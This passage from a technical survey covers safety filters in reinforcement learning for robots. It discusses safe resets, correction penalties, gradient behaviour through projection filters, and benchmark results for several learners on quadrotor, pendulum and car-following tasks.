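The filter's guarantee assumes every episode starts in the safe set, but random starting states often lie outside it. For example, a simulator might start the car at a random speed of up to 20 m/s and a random distance of up to 50 metres from the wall. None of these states violates the constraint, but the car will crash from one in six of them even under full braking. The learner also gets little information about how to do the task from such episodes.

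A safe reset uses the filter to screen the starting states. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe the procedure for a predictive filter:

1. Draw a random state that satisfies the constraints.
2. Try to solve the filter's planning problem from that state.
3. If there is a solution, start the episode there. Otherwise draw another state.

This avoids computing the safe set. If safe states are rare, the program may need many attempts. The procedure also rejects safe states if the filter's horizon is too short to find a plan from them. With the five-step horizon from the earlier example, the car would never start an episode faster than 20 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall. If the filter has slack variables, its problem always has a solution, so the test must check that the slack is zero.

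Software defaults can cause the same trouble. Kushwaha and Biron found that Safe-Control-Gym, a widely used set of simulated control tasks, replaced the starting ranges they had set for its quadrotors without warning. As a result, about a third of episodes with the two-dimensional quadrotor and two thirds with the three-dimensional one began outside the angle limit. Kushwaha and Biron restored their own settings and drew every starting state from the middle half of the allowed range.

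Unlike a simulated robot, a real one has to be physically returned to its starting state between training episodes. The filter in *Back to Base* (2025) keeps the robot safe and brings it back to a chosen region by the end of each episode, so nobody has to carry it there. In simulated training, an ordinary barrier filter gave similar safety but left the system far from that region. Plain SAC was unsafe in over 99% of episodes. A policy trained with the returning filter will generally still need it after training.

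### Testing the changes on a quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to the training of PPO: filtering the actions, penalising corrections and resetting safely. They used a predictive filter and a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. PPO recorded the actions it proposed. In simulation, PPO set the thrust of the four rotors 50 times a second and had to fly a figure eight within 5 seconds. The reward at each step was exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres from the reference position, so a perfect flight would score 250.

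The allowed region was 5% smaller than the figure eight, so the drone had to cut the corners to stay within the constraints. The constraints also limited its speed, tilt and rotation. The filter planned 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. Its constraints were soft, with slack variables that allowed slight violations.

They trained every combination of the three changes with five seeds each, using w = 1 for the correction penalty. Then they flew each policy with the filter from the same 100 safe starting states. Each change helped in a different way:

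- Filtering the actions brought violations during training close to zero.
- The correction penalty raised the return, made the controls smoother and reduced violations.
- Safe resets made learning much faster and also raised the return.

Combining all three changes gave the highest return, the fastest learning and the fewest violations. Runs with both filtering and safe resets reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training needed, and passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions. Some of the measured benefit of safe resets may be due to the test setup, since every test flight began in the kind of state those policies had started from in training.

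A second experiment compared standard training with training that used all three changes, varying the violation penalty β in the first and the correction penalty w in the second. The ± figures show the spread over seeds and starting states. The fifth column measures how abruptly the commands changed, so lower values mean smoother flight.

| Training | Penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter | Command changes | Training steps with violations | Time per step |
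|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | β = 0 | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Standard | β = 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 | 10.0 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms |
| Standard | β = 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Standard | β = 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 3.2 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
| All changes | w = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
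| All changes | w = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All changes | w = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| All changes | w = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

At 250 steps per episode, the 0.22% violation rate during training is about one violating step every two episodes, compared with more than 200 in every episode of unpenalised standard training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the soft constraints. No policy violated a constraint in the test flights with the filter.

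The gain in return is much smaller. The reported improvement is up to 7.3% over standard training without a penalty, but only 2.0% over the best standard setting, β = 0.1. (The means in the table give 6.9% and 1.8%.) The 3.8-point difference from the best baseline is small compared with a spread of about 14, and there were only five seeds. The policy with the highest return also flew less smoothly than that baseline. With w = 10, the return was almost the same as the baseline's and the flight was smoother.

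Training with w = 10 passed a return of 200 with 1.8 times fewer interactions than the fastest standard setting, β = 0.01. But each step took five times as long, so reaching that return took about 2.8 times as much computing time. Training with w = 10 did save computing time in reaching 80% of its final return, because it needed only a seventh of the steps.

Without the filter, the return at w = 1 fell from 214.1 to 31.2. At w = 10 the average return did not change but varied much more between flights. All the policies, including those with a high return, violated constraints without the filter. The standard policies scored better without it, because they had learned to fly on their own and the filter interfered.

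### From simulation to a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues again trained the policies in simulation for the flights with a real Crazyflie, randomly varying the dynamics and adding noise. The policy chose the desired roll and pitch 25 times a second and had to fly a horizontal figure eight twice in 15 seconds. The highest possible return was 375. They tested each setting in five flights with the filter.

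| Training | Penalty | Return | Command changes | Training steps with violations | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | β = 0 | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 | 47.7% | 14.4 ms |
| Standard | β = 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 | 14.3% | 14.2 ms |
| All changes | w = 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 | 11.9% | 16.4 ms |
| All changes | w = 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 | 6.3% | 16.4 ms |
| All changes | w = 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 | 2.7% | 16.1 ms |

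The choice of baseline matters even more here. The best filtered policy beat the unpenalised baseline by 20%, but the penalised one by only about 1.5%. The penalised baseline also flew more smoothly than any of the filtered policies. The filter added about 2 milliseconds to each training step, which was a small part of the total because this more detailed simulator was already slow. Reducing the number of interactions would therefore reduce computing time by almost the same percentage.

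The filter was also less reliable than in the first experiment. The largest measured model error was 0.1267, but because the data contained many outliers, the filter's bound was set at 0.0515, the mean error plus three standard deviations. Some errors exceed this bound, so the filter's formal guarantee does not hold on this drone.

### How a penalty can mislead

In theory, a correction penalty of any size leaves the best achievable return unchanged, provided the filter would not change its own outputs if a policy proposed them. A new policy could directly propose the actions that the filter would have executed for the best policy without a penalty. It would earn the same reward and never be penalized. No policy can do better, because a penalty can only lower the return. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make a similar argument, but add that in practice the penalty's weight affects the learned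 policy.

In simulation, raising the penalty weight w from 1 to 100 lowered the return from 214.1 to 202.4, which is hardly better than standard training without a penalty. One likely reason is exploration noise. A policy that proposes exactly the largest safe velocity incurs no penalty, but with noise added, its proposals will exceed the limit half the time. To avoid penalties, the policy has to keep its average proposal well below the limit.

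The wall example shows how large this effect is. Suppose the reward for one step at x = 0.8 is the executed velocity, so the best safe action is 0.4 m/s. The policy is a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the policy mean that maximizes expected reward after subtracting the squared penalty.

| Weight w | Best mean, m/s | Average executed velocity, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
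| 10 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| 100 | −0.57 | −0.58 |

With w = 10 or more, the point on average moves away from the wall, although the reward is for moving towards it. A policy trained with w = 10 still averages 0.38 m/s if the standard deviation is only 0.05. A large weight is therefore most harmful while the policy is exploring widely, and the policy may then stop trying the actions near the limit that would have given the highest reward.

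The penalty also affects decisions made long before a correction. Markgraf and colleagues show that the critic's value equals the expected task reward minus the expected discounted sum of all future penalties. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.64 at every step adds up to 64. A learner may therefore avoid a narrow passage where it predicts many corrections, even if going through it is safe and the only way to the goal.

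Too small a penalty can be just as bad as too large a one. With no penalty, 4 of Kushwaha and Biron's 10 cart runs never learned and ended with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. With a weight of 0.3 on their rescaled penalty, all four recovered, because the penalty steered the learner back towards safe actions. With a weight of 1, one of the four recovered only partly.

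A penalty can also make it worthwhile to end an episode early. The *Ablation Study* added 5 to every reward in its pendulum task to keep most rewards positive, because a learner that collects mostly negative rewards may learn to end the episode as quickly as possible. A large correction penalty can make the rewards negative again. A valid filter prevents the learner from ending an episode by crashing, but the learner may be able to end it in other ways. In the docking tasks, for example, an episode also ends when the spacecraft drifts more than 200 metres from its target.

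Krasowski and colleagues warn that the adaption penalty may fail altogether if the learner exploits the changed reward. The penalised return can hide this failure because it rises when the policy needs fewer corrections, even if the policy is getting worse at its task. They therefore leave the penalty out when they report a policy's performance, as do Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues.

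## How the filter affects the policy gradient

An engineer can put a projection filter in the environment or in the policy. If the filter is in the environment, it corrects the policy's output, and the learning algorithm gets information about the filter only from the data. If it is in the policy, it is the last layer of the network, and the algorithm passes gradients back through it. For the same proposed action, the machine executes the same action in both cases, so the choice does not affect safety, but it can affect learning because the algorithm estimates the policy gradient differently.

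### Gradients with the filter in either place

Let a be the proposed action and u = φ(s, a) the executed one. The critic learns the value of a if the filter is in the environment, and the value of u if it is in the policy. Markgraf and colleagues, who published the final version of their comparison in March 2026, give these estimates of the gradient:

| Policy | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy |
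|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | ∇ log π(a) · A(s, a) | ∇ log π(a) · A(s, u) |
| Deterministic | ∇μ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a) | ∇μ(s) · ∇ₐφ(s, a) · ∇ᵤQ(s, u) |

The learner averages each expression over the states it visits. π(a) is the probability density of proposing action a in state s, and μ(s) is the action a deterministic policy proposes in that state. ∇ without a subscript is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters θ.

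The deterministic estimates use the chain rule to multiply the effect of the parameters on the proposal by the effect of the proposal on the critic's value. When the filter is part of the policy, the product also includes the Jacobian ∇ₐφ, which measures how the executed action changes when the proposal changes.

If both critics were exact, the two deterministic estimates would be equal. Proposing a has the same value as executing φ(s, a), and the extra factor comes from applying the chain rule to that equality. In practice, the critics are neural networks that only approximate these values, so the estimates differ. In the first arrangement, the critic has to learn the filter's effect from examples, whereas in the second the learner calculates it.

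The stochastic estimates look alike because of a result by Gros and colleagues. When the filter is part of the policy, the executed action may have no density, so the term one would expect in the gradient, ∇ log of that density, is not always available. In the earlier example of a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the filter executes exactly 0.4 m/s in 88% of cases, and a distribution that gives a single point positive probability has no density.

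Gros and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the projection with a smooth approximation that keeps every action slightly inside the safe set and never maps two nearby proposals to the same action. The executed action then has an ordinary density, equal to the proposal's density times a factor for how much the approximation stretches or squeezes the action space. This factor does not depend on θ, so it disappears from the derivative of the log density. As the approximation approaches the true projection, the gradient estimate approaches the one in the table. The result also holds for predictive filters if the cost they assign to the later steps of their plans does not depend on θ.

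### How to differentiate a projection

The Jacobian is the derivative of an optimisation problem's solution, and a learner can compute it without differentiating every step of the solver. In the wall example, the barrier filter allows velocities up to 0.4 m/s when the point is at x = 0.8.

1. Write the projection as a problem: minimise ½(u − a)² subject to u ≤ 0.4.
2. Write down the equations that the solution satisfies. For a proposal above 0.4, they are u − a + m = 0 and u = 0.4, where m is the multiplier of the constraint. If a = 1, then m = 0.6.
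3. Change the proposal by a small amount da and require both equations to keep holding. This gives du − da + dm = 0 and du = 0.
4. Solve for the changes. The result is du/da = 0 and dm/da = 1, so a larger proposal changes only the multiplier.

When the proposed action a is below 0.4, the constraint is inactive, so u equals a and the derivative of u with respect to a is 1. The derivative is undefined at exactly 0.4, where it jumps from 1 to 0, but a learner almost never encounters that case.

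The same steps work with many action components and constraints. Step 3 then gives a system of linear equations, and the implicit function theorem guarantees a unique answer if the active constraints are independent and the solution meets a standard curvature condition. Libraries such as cvxpylayers, which Markgraf and colleagues used, automate the procedure.

With several action components, the Jacobian is a matrix. Gros and colleagues show that it equals NNᵀ where the boundary of the safe set is flat. The columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors along the boundary, so multiplying a gradient by this matrix keeps the part along the boundary and removes the part perpendicular to it. Suppose the point can move in a plane and the wall limits only its forward velocity. While the filter is correcting that velocity, the learner still gets a gradient for the sideways velocity but none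 for the forward one. In a corner between two walls, it may get no gradient for either velocity.

A curved boundary also weakens the part of the gradient that remains. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposed action lies 3 units from its centre, the projection shrinks small changes parallel to the boundary to a third of their size, and the remaining gradient shrinks by the same factor.

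### Action aliasing

Suppose again that the goal is at 0.5 and the reward is minus the distance to it after the step. At x = 0.8, the filter changes proposals of 0.5, 1 and 3 m/s to 0.4 m/s, so all three lead to the same next position and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The table also includes a safe proposal for comparison, and its slopes are for the immediate reward only.

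| Proposed, m/s | Executed, m/s | Next position | Reward | Slope of reward | Squared penalty | Slope after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.30 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.84 | −0.34 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.84 | −0.34 | 0 | 0.36 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.84 | −0.34 | 0 | 6.76 | −5.2 |

With the filter in the environment, the exact critic is flat above 0.4, so a deterministic policy that proposes 1 gets no gradient. With the filter in the policy, the critic has a slope at the executed velocity of 0.4, but the filter's Jacobian is zero, so the policy gradient is still zero. In both cases, the gradient does not move the policy toward a lower velocity.

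The squared correction penalty gives the three proposals different rewards, so the gradient points back towards the safe velocities. This works directly only if the penalty is in the reward and the filter is in the environment. If the filter is in the policy, a penalty in the reward changes the task critic, but the learner still multiplies that critic's slope by a Jacobian of zero.

In several dimensions, aliasing maps all proposals on a line that leaves the safe set at a right angle to the same safe action. At a corner, it does this to a whole wedge of proposals. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf et al., 2025) proves that when the safe set is a zonotope, the filter's Jacobian has full rank inside the set and loses rank outside it wherever the Jacobian is defined. The paper's learner differentiates through both a simulator and the filter,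 so it depends on these Jacobians at every step.

*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) had already identified the zero-gradient problem for filters built into the policy, and traced it to the policy update's dependence on the projection layer. *FlowPG* (2024) reports that the problem is particularly harmful early in training. At that stage, the policy has had the least chance to learn which actions are safe.

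Aliasing hurts a stochastic policy less than a deterministic one, because some of the stochastic policy's proposals may be safe. In the Gaussian example, the gradient with respect to the mean is about 12% of what it would be without a filter, because about 12% of proposals are safe. This advantage disappears quickly as the mean moves away from the safe set, and at a mean of 2, less than 0.1% of the gradient is left.

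A learned critic is rarely exactly flat, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that its errors may help. A neural network tends to round off the kink at 0.4, so some of the slope from the safe side may extend to nearby unsafe proposals. The Jacobian has no such errors because it is calculated from the constraints, and it loses rank regardless of how well the critic has learned.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both problems with a single state of a quadrotor task. They trained a critic for that state and updated one proposed action with 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best action, which happened to be safe. With the filter in the environment, it settled outside the safe set, and its projection onto the set was not the best safe action. With the filter in the policy, it made no progress perpendicular to the safe set's boundary.

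### Which learners notice the difference

As noted earlier, Markgraf and colleagues found that the best achievable value is the same in both arrangements. In each, the policy turns a state into a proposal, the filter turns the proposal into a safe action, and the machine turns that action into a next state and a reward. The arrangements differ only in how they label the filtering step. Since every safe action is the projection of some proposal, any safe policy is available in both, so the best achievable value is the same.

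A stronger result covers stochastic policies that use generalised advantage estimation, as A2C does in their experiments. This method estimates the advantage of an action from what happens afterwards:

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, with δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later steps get. The formula contains rewards and state values but no action, so for the step from 0.80 to 0.84, the learner computes the same advantage whether it treats the action as 1 or as 0.4. In both cases it also evaluates ∇ log π at the proposed action. Two learners that start with the same parameters and the same data therefore make identical updates and end with the same policy.

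Deterministic learners such as TD3 have no such guarantee. Their critic takes an action as input, and training it on the proposed action can lead to a different policy than training it on the executed action.

The analysis leaves out PPO and SAC, because their additional features would require much longer derivations. For PPO, the equality probably still holds. It usually relies on the same advantage estimates, and its probability ratio can use the proposed action in both arrangements. SAC is a harder case. Its policy is stochastic, but it improves that policy by differentiating the critic with respect to the action, as TD3 does. It also rewards randomness, which it measures with the log-density of the action, and a projected action has no ordinary density on the boundary. (Emam and colleagues did train SAC with a differentiable robust barrier layer.)

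### Restoring the missing gradient

The simplest remedy for a filter in the policy is to add a term to the policy's loss:

w ‖μ(s) − φ(s, μ(s))‖²

Markgraf and colleagues call this the per-sample loss. It resembles the correction penalty but acts on the policy directly rather than through the critic. In the wall example, it pushes a proposal of 1 down towards 0.4. The push weakens as the proposal approaches 0.4 and is zero there, so small gradient steps never carry the proposal past the boundary, even if the best velocity is −3. In a real network, momentum or updates for other states may still carry it across. The loss also includes only the present correction, not the later ones that follow from it.

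Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a penalty critic, a separate network that takes the proposed action and estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties. The learner subtracts this critic's gradient from the policy gradient. That part of the update does not pass through the filter, so the filter's Jacobian cannot cancel it. In a one-state example, the penalty critic moved the proposal into the interior of the safe set, whereas the per-sample loss left it on the boundary. The gradient of an exact penalty critic would also shrink to zero as a proposal approached the boundary from outside, so the network's smoothness probably helped move the proposal into the interior.

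Other methods avoid the Jacobian. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* uses an update based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At the executed velocity of 0.4, the critic's slope is negative, so the safe velocity furthest in the direction of improvement is −3. With a step size of 0.1, the target is 0.4 + 0.1 × (−3 − 0.4) = 0.06. The learner then trains the network to output 0.06 by ordinary regression, which does not need the filter's derivative. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) describes this method alongside the more common approach of penalising constraint violations. *FlowPG* replaces the projection layer with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps simple random numbers to allowed actions.

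An engineer could also keep the projection but leave its Jacobian out of the update. Gros and colleagues show that this biases the gradient, but the bias is useful in the wall example. The true gradient there is zero, while the critic's slope at 0.4 is −0.1, so the update lowers the proposal and eventually makes it safe. If moving towards the wall were rewarded, the same update would keep raising the proposal. The executed action in this state would not change, but the policy could change in other states because they all share one network.

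The ray mask from the section on other filters does not alias. From x = 0.8, it turns proposals of 0.5, 1 and 3 into −0.59, −0.39 and 0.4, and it keeps about 40% of the gradient in this direction. But it also changes safe actions, turning a proposed 0 into −0.79. Walter and colleagues developed a version based on the hyperbolic tangent that changes safe actions less. In this example, it turns 0 into −0.19 and the three unsafe proposals into 0.05, 0.21 and 0.4. It keeps less of the gradient for unsafe proposals, about 24% at a proposal of 1.

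Researchers have also tried replacing the ray mask's Jacobian with the identity matrix. The resulting gradient points in the right direction if the action with the highest reward is safe. If that action is unsafe, the policy converges to the point where the line from the centre of the safe set to that action crosses the set's boundary, which may not be the best safe action.

A filter with slack keeps some gradient too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses a filter that corrects only part of the violation when its safety critics disagree. If such a filter removes 90% of the excess velocity in the wall example, proposals of 0.5, 1 and 3 become 0.41, 0.46 and 0.66. These actions remain distinct for the learner, but all three still violate the barrier condition. A filter that always moves an unsafe action to the closest safe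 one cannot avoid aliasing.

That method combines the two arrangements. The PPO update treats the filter as part of the environment, while an added loss, much like the per-sample loss, sends gradients through the filter. With this method, a simulated four-legged robot fell less often under disturbances than with plain PPO. But the ablation varied how far ahead the safety critic predicts, so it does not isolate the effect of the added loss.

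### Tests with TD3 and A2C

Markgraf and colleagues compared the arrangements on four simulated tasks:

- balancing a pendulum
- holding a quadrotor with two rotors at a fixed position
- steering a point robot around three obstacles to a goal
- running a battery and a heat pump in a house, to keep the rooms comfortable and the electricity bill low

In the first two tasks, good performance and safety mostly require the same actions. In the navigation task they conflict, because at least one obstacle always lies between the start and the goal. In the energy task they agree or conflict depending on whether cost or comfort matters more at the time.

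They used TD3 as the deterministic learner and A2C as the stochastic one. They trained each configuration seven times and evaluated every trained policy with ten random seeds. They tuned each learner's hyperparameters without a filter and kept them for all the other runs. For the penalties and the per-sample loss, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives TD3's mean return for each remedy at its best weight. Returns closer to zero are better.

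| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, TD3 did clearly worse with the filter in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Several of those training runs did not converge, which lowered the averages. Markgraf and colleagues saw no convergence failures with the filter in the environment. This fits their explanation that a learned critic's errors reduce the effect of aliasing, while the Jacobian always loses rank.

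When the filter was treated as part of the policy, both remedies raised the return on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on tasks where the best action often lies inside the safe set, while the per-sample loss did better on the navigation task, where the best safe action is usually on the boundary. In statistical tests, at least one of the two remedies always matched or beat treating the filter as part of the environment and adding a reward penalty.

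The advantage is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because each remedy had four chances to do well, one for each weight, while the plain versions had one. Returns also varied widely. In the navigation task, their standard deviation was about 20 for most settings, larger than most of the differences between columns.

The reward penalty was the least reliable remedy for TD3. It lowered the return at every weight in the pendulum and energy tasks. The pendulum's return fell to −45.5 at a weight of 2, whereas with the per-sample loss it stayed between −8.1 and −8.8 at all four weights. In the energy task, the policy trained with a weight of 1 learned to avoid the filter, which reduced corrections per episode from 17 to zero, but its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1.

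In the navigation task, with a large penalty weight of 2, corrections rose from 84 to 97 per episode and the return fell to −48.1. Perhaps the robot no longer found its way past the obstacles and spent the rest of the episode near them.

As the theory predicts, A2C without remedies had identical returns and numbers of corrections in both arrangements on each of the four tasks, so the table shows them in one column.

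| Task | No remedy, either place | Reward penalty | Per-sample loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 | −7.1 |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.3 | −58.6 |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 | −24.8 |
| Energy | −14.1 | −13.4 | – |

The last entry is missing because the figures Markgraf and colleagues report for it are identical to TD3's at all four weights, which is probably a copying error. The penalty critic gave exactly the same results as the reward penalty on the first three tasks and slightly better results on the energy task.

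A2C's failure on the pendulum shows that updates can be identical and still be bad. The filter corrected about 170 actions per episode, and the policy hardly learned the task. Either remedy improved performance greatly. Markgraf and colleagues write that penalties usually work better than the per-sample loss for stochastic policies, but on the pendulum the per-sample loss worked far better. In the navigation task, A2C performed better without a remedy than with any of them, and it also outperformed every version of TD3.

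### The cost of passing gradients through the filter

With the filter in the policy instead of the environment, TD3 took about 3.6 times as long to train for the same number of steps in the navigation task, 6 times as long on the pendulum, and 12 times as long on the quadrotor and in the energy task. A filter in the environment solves one projection per step. With the filter in the policy, the learner also has to solve projections for whole batches of recorded states and differentiate the ones it uses to update the policy.

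The cost depends on the form of the constraints. In the navigation task, the program had to find the closest point in a known set of safe actions. In the other tasks, it had to make sure that every state the machine might reach next lay inside a safe set, which is a much larger problem. A barrier filter with a single constraint and no actuator limits would be far cheaper, since its Jacobian has a closed form:

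I − nnᵀ/‖n‖²

where I is the identity matrix and n is the direction L_g h in which the filter corrects the action.

Yun and colleagues also pass gradients through their filter, which has many constraints because it checks the backup manoeuvre at many points in time. For their ten-dimensional quadrotor, adding two walls to an environment with a ceiling raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312. Training time on one graphics processor rose only from 12.75 to 14.38 hours, and the time to compute an action rose from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds.

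The projection does not limit what the policy can represent, since a suitable network followed by the projection can provably approximate any continuous policy that the filter accepts. But gradient ascent may still be unable to find a policy that can be represented, and this result does not rule out the zero gradients described above.

In the quadrotor test, a policy trained without the filter was still safe when the filter was added afterwards, but it followed its path 41–45% less accurately than the policy trained through the filter. This difference could come from practising with the filter, from receiving gradients through it, or from both. A policy trained with the same filter in the environment would get only the practice, so comparing it with the policy trained through the filter would show how much the gradients contribute.

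## The same filter tested with different learners

A valid filter keeps the machine safe under any learner, but an engineer also needs to know whether TRPO, DDPG and SAC will all learn the task under it. Few studies have tested this directly by keeping the filter fixed and changing the learner. In those that have, safety carried over between learners much more reliably than good returns did.

### RL-CBF with TRPO and DDPG

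Cheng, Orosz and colleagues describe RL-CBF as the first algorithm to combine control barrier functions with model-free reinforcement learning. They applied the same barrier filter, with its Gaussian-process margin, to both TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, and DDPG, an off-policy one.

RL-CBF also does something that an ordinary filter does not. It remembers its earlier corrections and adds them to the policy's output:

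1. In the first round of training, the policy proposes an action, the filter adds the smallest correction that makes it safe, and the machine executes the sum.
2. After the learner has updated the policy, the program adds the first round's correction to the new policy's output before passing it to the filter.
3. Every later round adds all the earlier corrections in the same way, and the filter corrects only what is still unsafe.

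In the wall example, the filter allows at most 0.4 m/s at x = 0.8. If the policy outputs 1, the correction is −0.6. If the updated policy then outputs 1.1, the program first adds the stored −0.6, so the filter receives 0.5 and adds another −0.1. The stored correction for this state is now −0.7.

The learner therefore explores around the velocity the machine executed instead of around 1. This should reduce the aliasing problem from the previous section. For a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.5, the stored correction moves the mean from 1 to roughly 0.4, which raises the share of safe proposals from about 12% to about half.

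Computing the stored corrections exactly would require keeping every earlier policy network and solving a quadratic program for each one at every step. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues instead train a second neural network to reproduce their sum, using data from the previous round. The controller then needs only two networks and one quadratic program. Errors in the second network cannot make an action unsafe, because the filter still checks the combined action.

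### A performance bound for TRPO only

With exact stored corrections and TRPO as the base learner, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the policy can get in one update:

J(new proposal) ≥ J(previous executed policy) − 2λγδ / (1 − γ)²

J is the expected return, and the new proposal is the policy's output plus the stored corrections, before the filter makes its newest correction. δ is TRPO's limit on the size of an update, and λ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new proposal's expected advantage. The bound is loose: with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the return to fall by up to 198λ.

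It also describes a policy slightly different from the one the machine executes, because the newest correction is missing. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues consider this a minor issue because that correction quickly shrinks to zero as the policy learns to stay in the safe region.

The performance bound does not hold for the practical version because the second network only approximates the earlier corrections. TRPO limits how far the new policy may move from its starting point, and the proof requires that starting point to be exactly the policy the machine executed in the previous round. The approximation shifts the starting point by an amount TRPO does not control. The theorem gives no performance bound for DDPG, even with exact corrections.

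### The pendulum and the line of cars

In the first experiment, the learner had to keep a simulated pendulum upright, and the filter had to keep it within 1 radian of vertical. The filter's model overstated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. The effect of a torque is inversely proportional to the mass times the length squared, so the model predicted only 36% of the real effect.

The Gaussian process in RL-CBF estimates an error that depends only on the state, but in this test the error also grows with the torque, so the safety guarantee does not strictly apply. Even so, the pendulum never left the safe region with either learner.

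Both filtered learners quickly came close to the best possible return. Plain TRPO and DDPG sometimes found equally good policies, but more slowly and less reliably, and they severely violated the limit while learning. Under the first filtered policies, the pendulum stayed near the edge of the safe region, where the filter intervened just enough to keep it inside. By the end of training, the filter no longer intervened.

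In the second experiment, five cars drove in a line. The learner controlled the fourth car's acceleration and had to save fuel without getting too close to the cars ahead and behind. The reward penalised gaps under 3 metres, and the filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 metres. The filter's model ignored drag and described the other drivers inaccurately, and the simulator added random noise to every car's acceleration.

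Neither filtered learner violated the 2-metre limit in the experiments, while almost all trials with plain TRPO or DDPG had collisions, even late in training. Filtered TRPO learned faster than plain TRPO and ended with a higher return. Filtered DDPG did better than plain DDPG, but neither version found a good controller.

The filter also kept DDPG safe, but DDPG still failed at the task. The filter probably did not cause this failure, since DDPG did even worse without it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues do not investigate the cause, which could be DDPG itself or its settings. They also cannot separate the benefit of the filter from that of the stored corrections, because they compared the complete method only with learners that have neither.

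### A benchmark with five learners

Krasowski and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They trained TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions. They trained each learner with projection, replacement and masking, using ten random seeds per configuration. The tasks were to hold a pendulum upright and to keep a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane at a fixed position despite random disturbances.

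All the methods used the same safe set, so differences between them come from how they change unsafe actions. The set is a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. For each proposed action, the filter computes every state that the disturbances could lead to in the next step, and accepts the action if they all lie inside the polytope. For each face, it only needs to check the state that reaches furthest towards that face.

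In the wall example, suppose disturbances can move the point by up to 0.02 metres per step. The furthest next position is x + 0.1u + 0.02, which must not exceed 1. At x = 0.8, this allows any velocity up to 1.8 m/s. Because the condition is linear in the action, projection is again a quadratic program.

No filtered learner violated a constraint on either task, during or after training. On the quadrotor, when the five learners recorded their proposed actions without a penalty, replacing unsafe proposals with random safe actions gave the highest average return. This method also intervened much less often than projection. A constant correction penalty raised the average return for both methods above that of the unfiltered learners.

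The pendulum task was too easy to distinguish most of the methods. Nearly all configurations ended with an average reward between −0.06 and −0.15. PPO with projection did clearly worse when it recorded executed actions, averaging −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones.

### What the averages hide

Averages over five learners can hide that a method works well with one and badly with another. Krasowski and colleagues give separate results for each learner in their appendix, taken from test flights of the trained quadrotor policies. The table shows the average reward, where values closer to zero are better, and in brackets the share of steps on which the filter changed the action. All the learners in the table recorded their proposed actions.

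| Learner | Projection | Projection, penalty | Random replacement | Random replacement, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| SAC | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| DQN | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) |
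| Average | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.16 |

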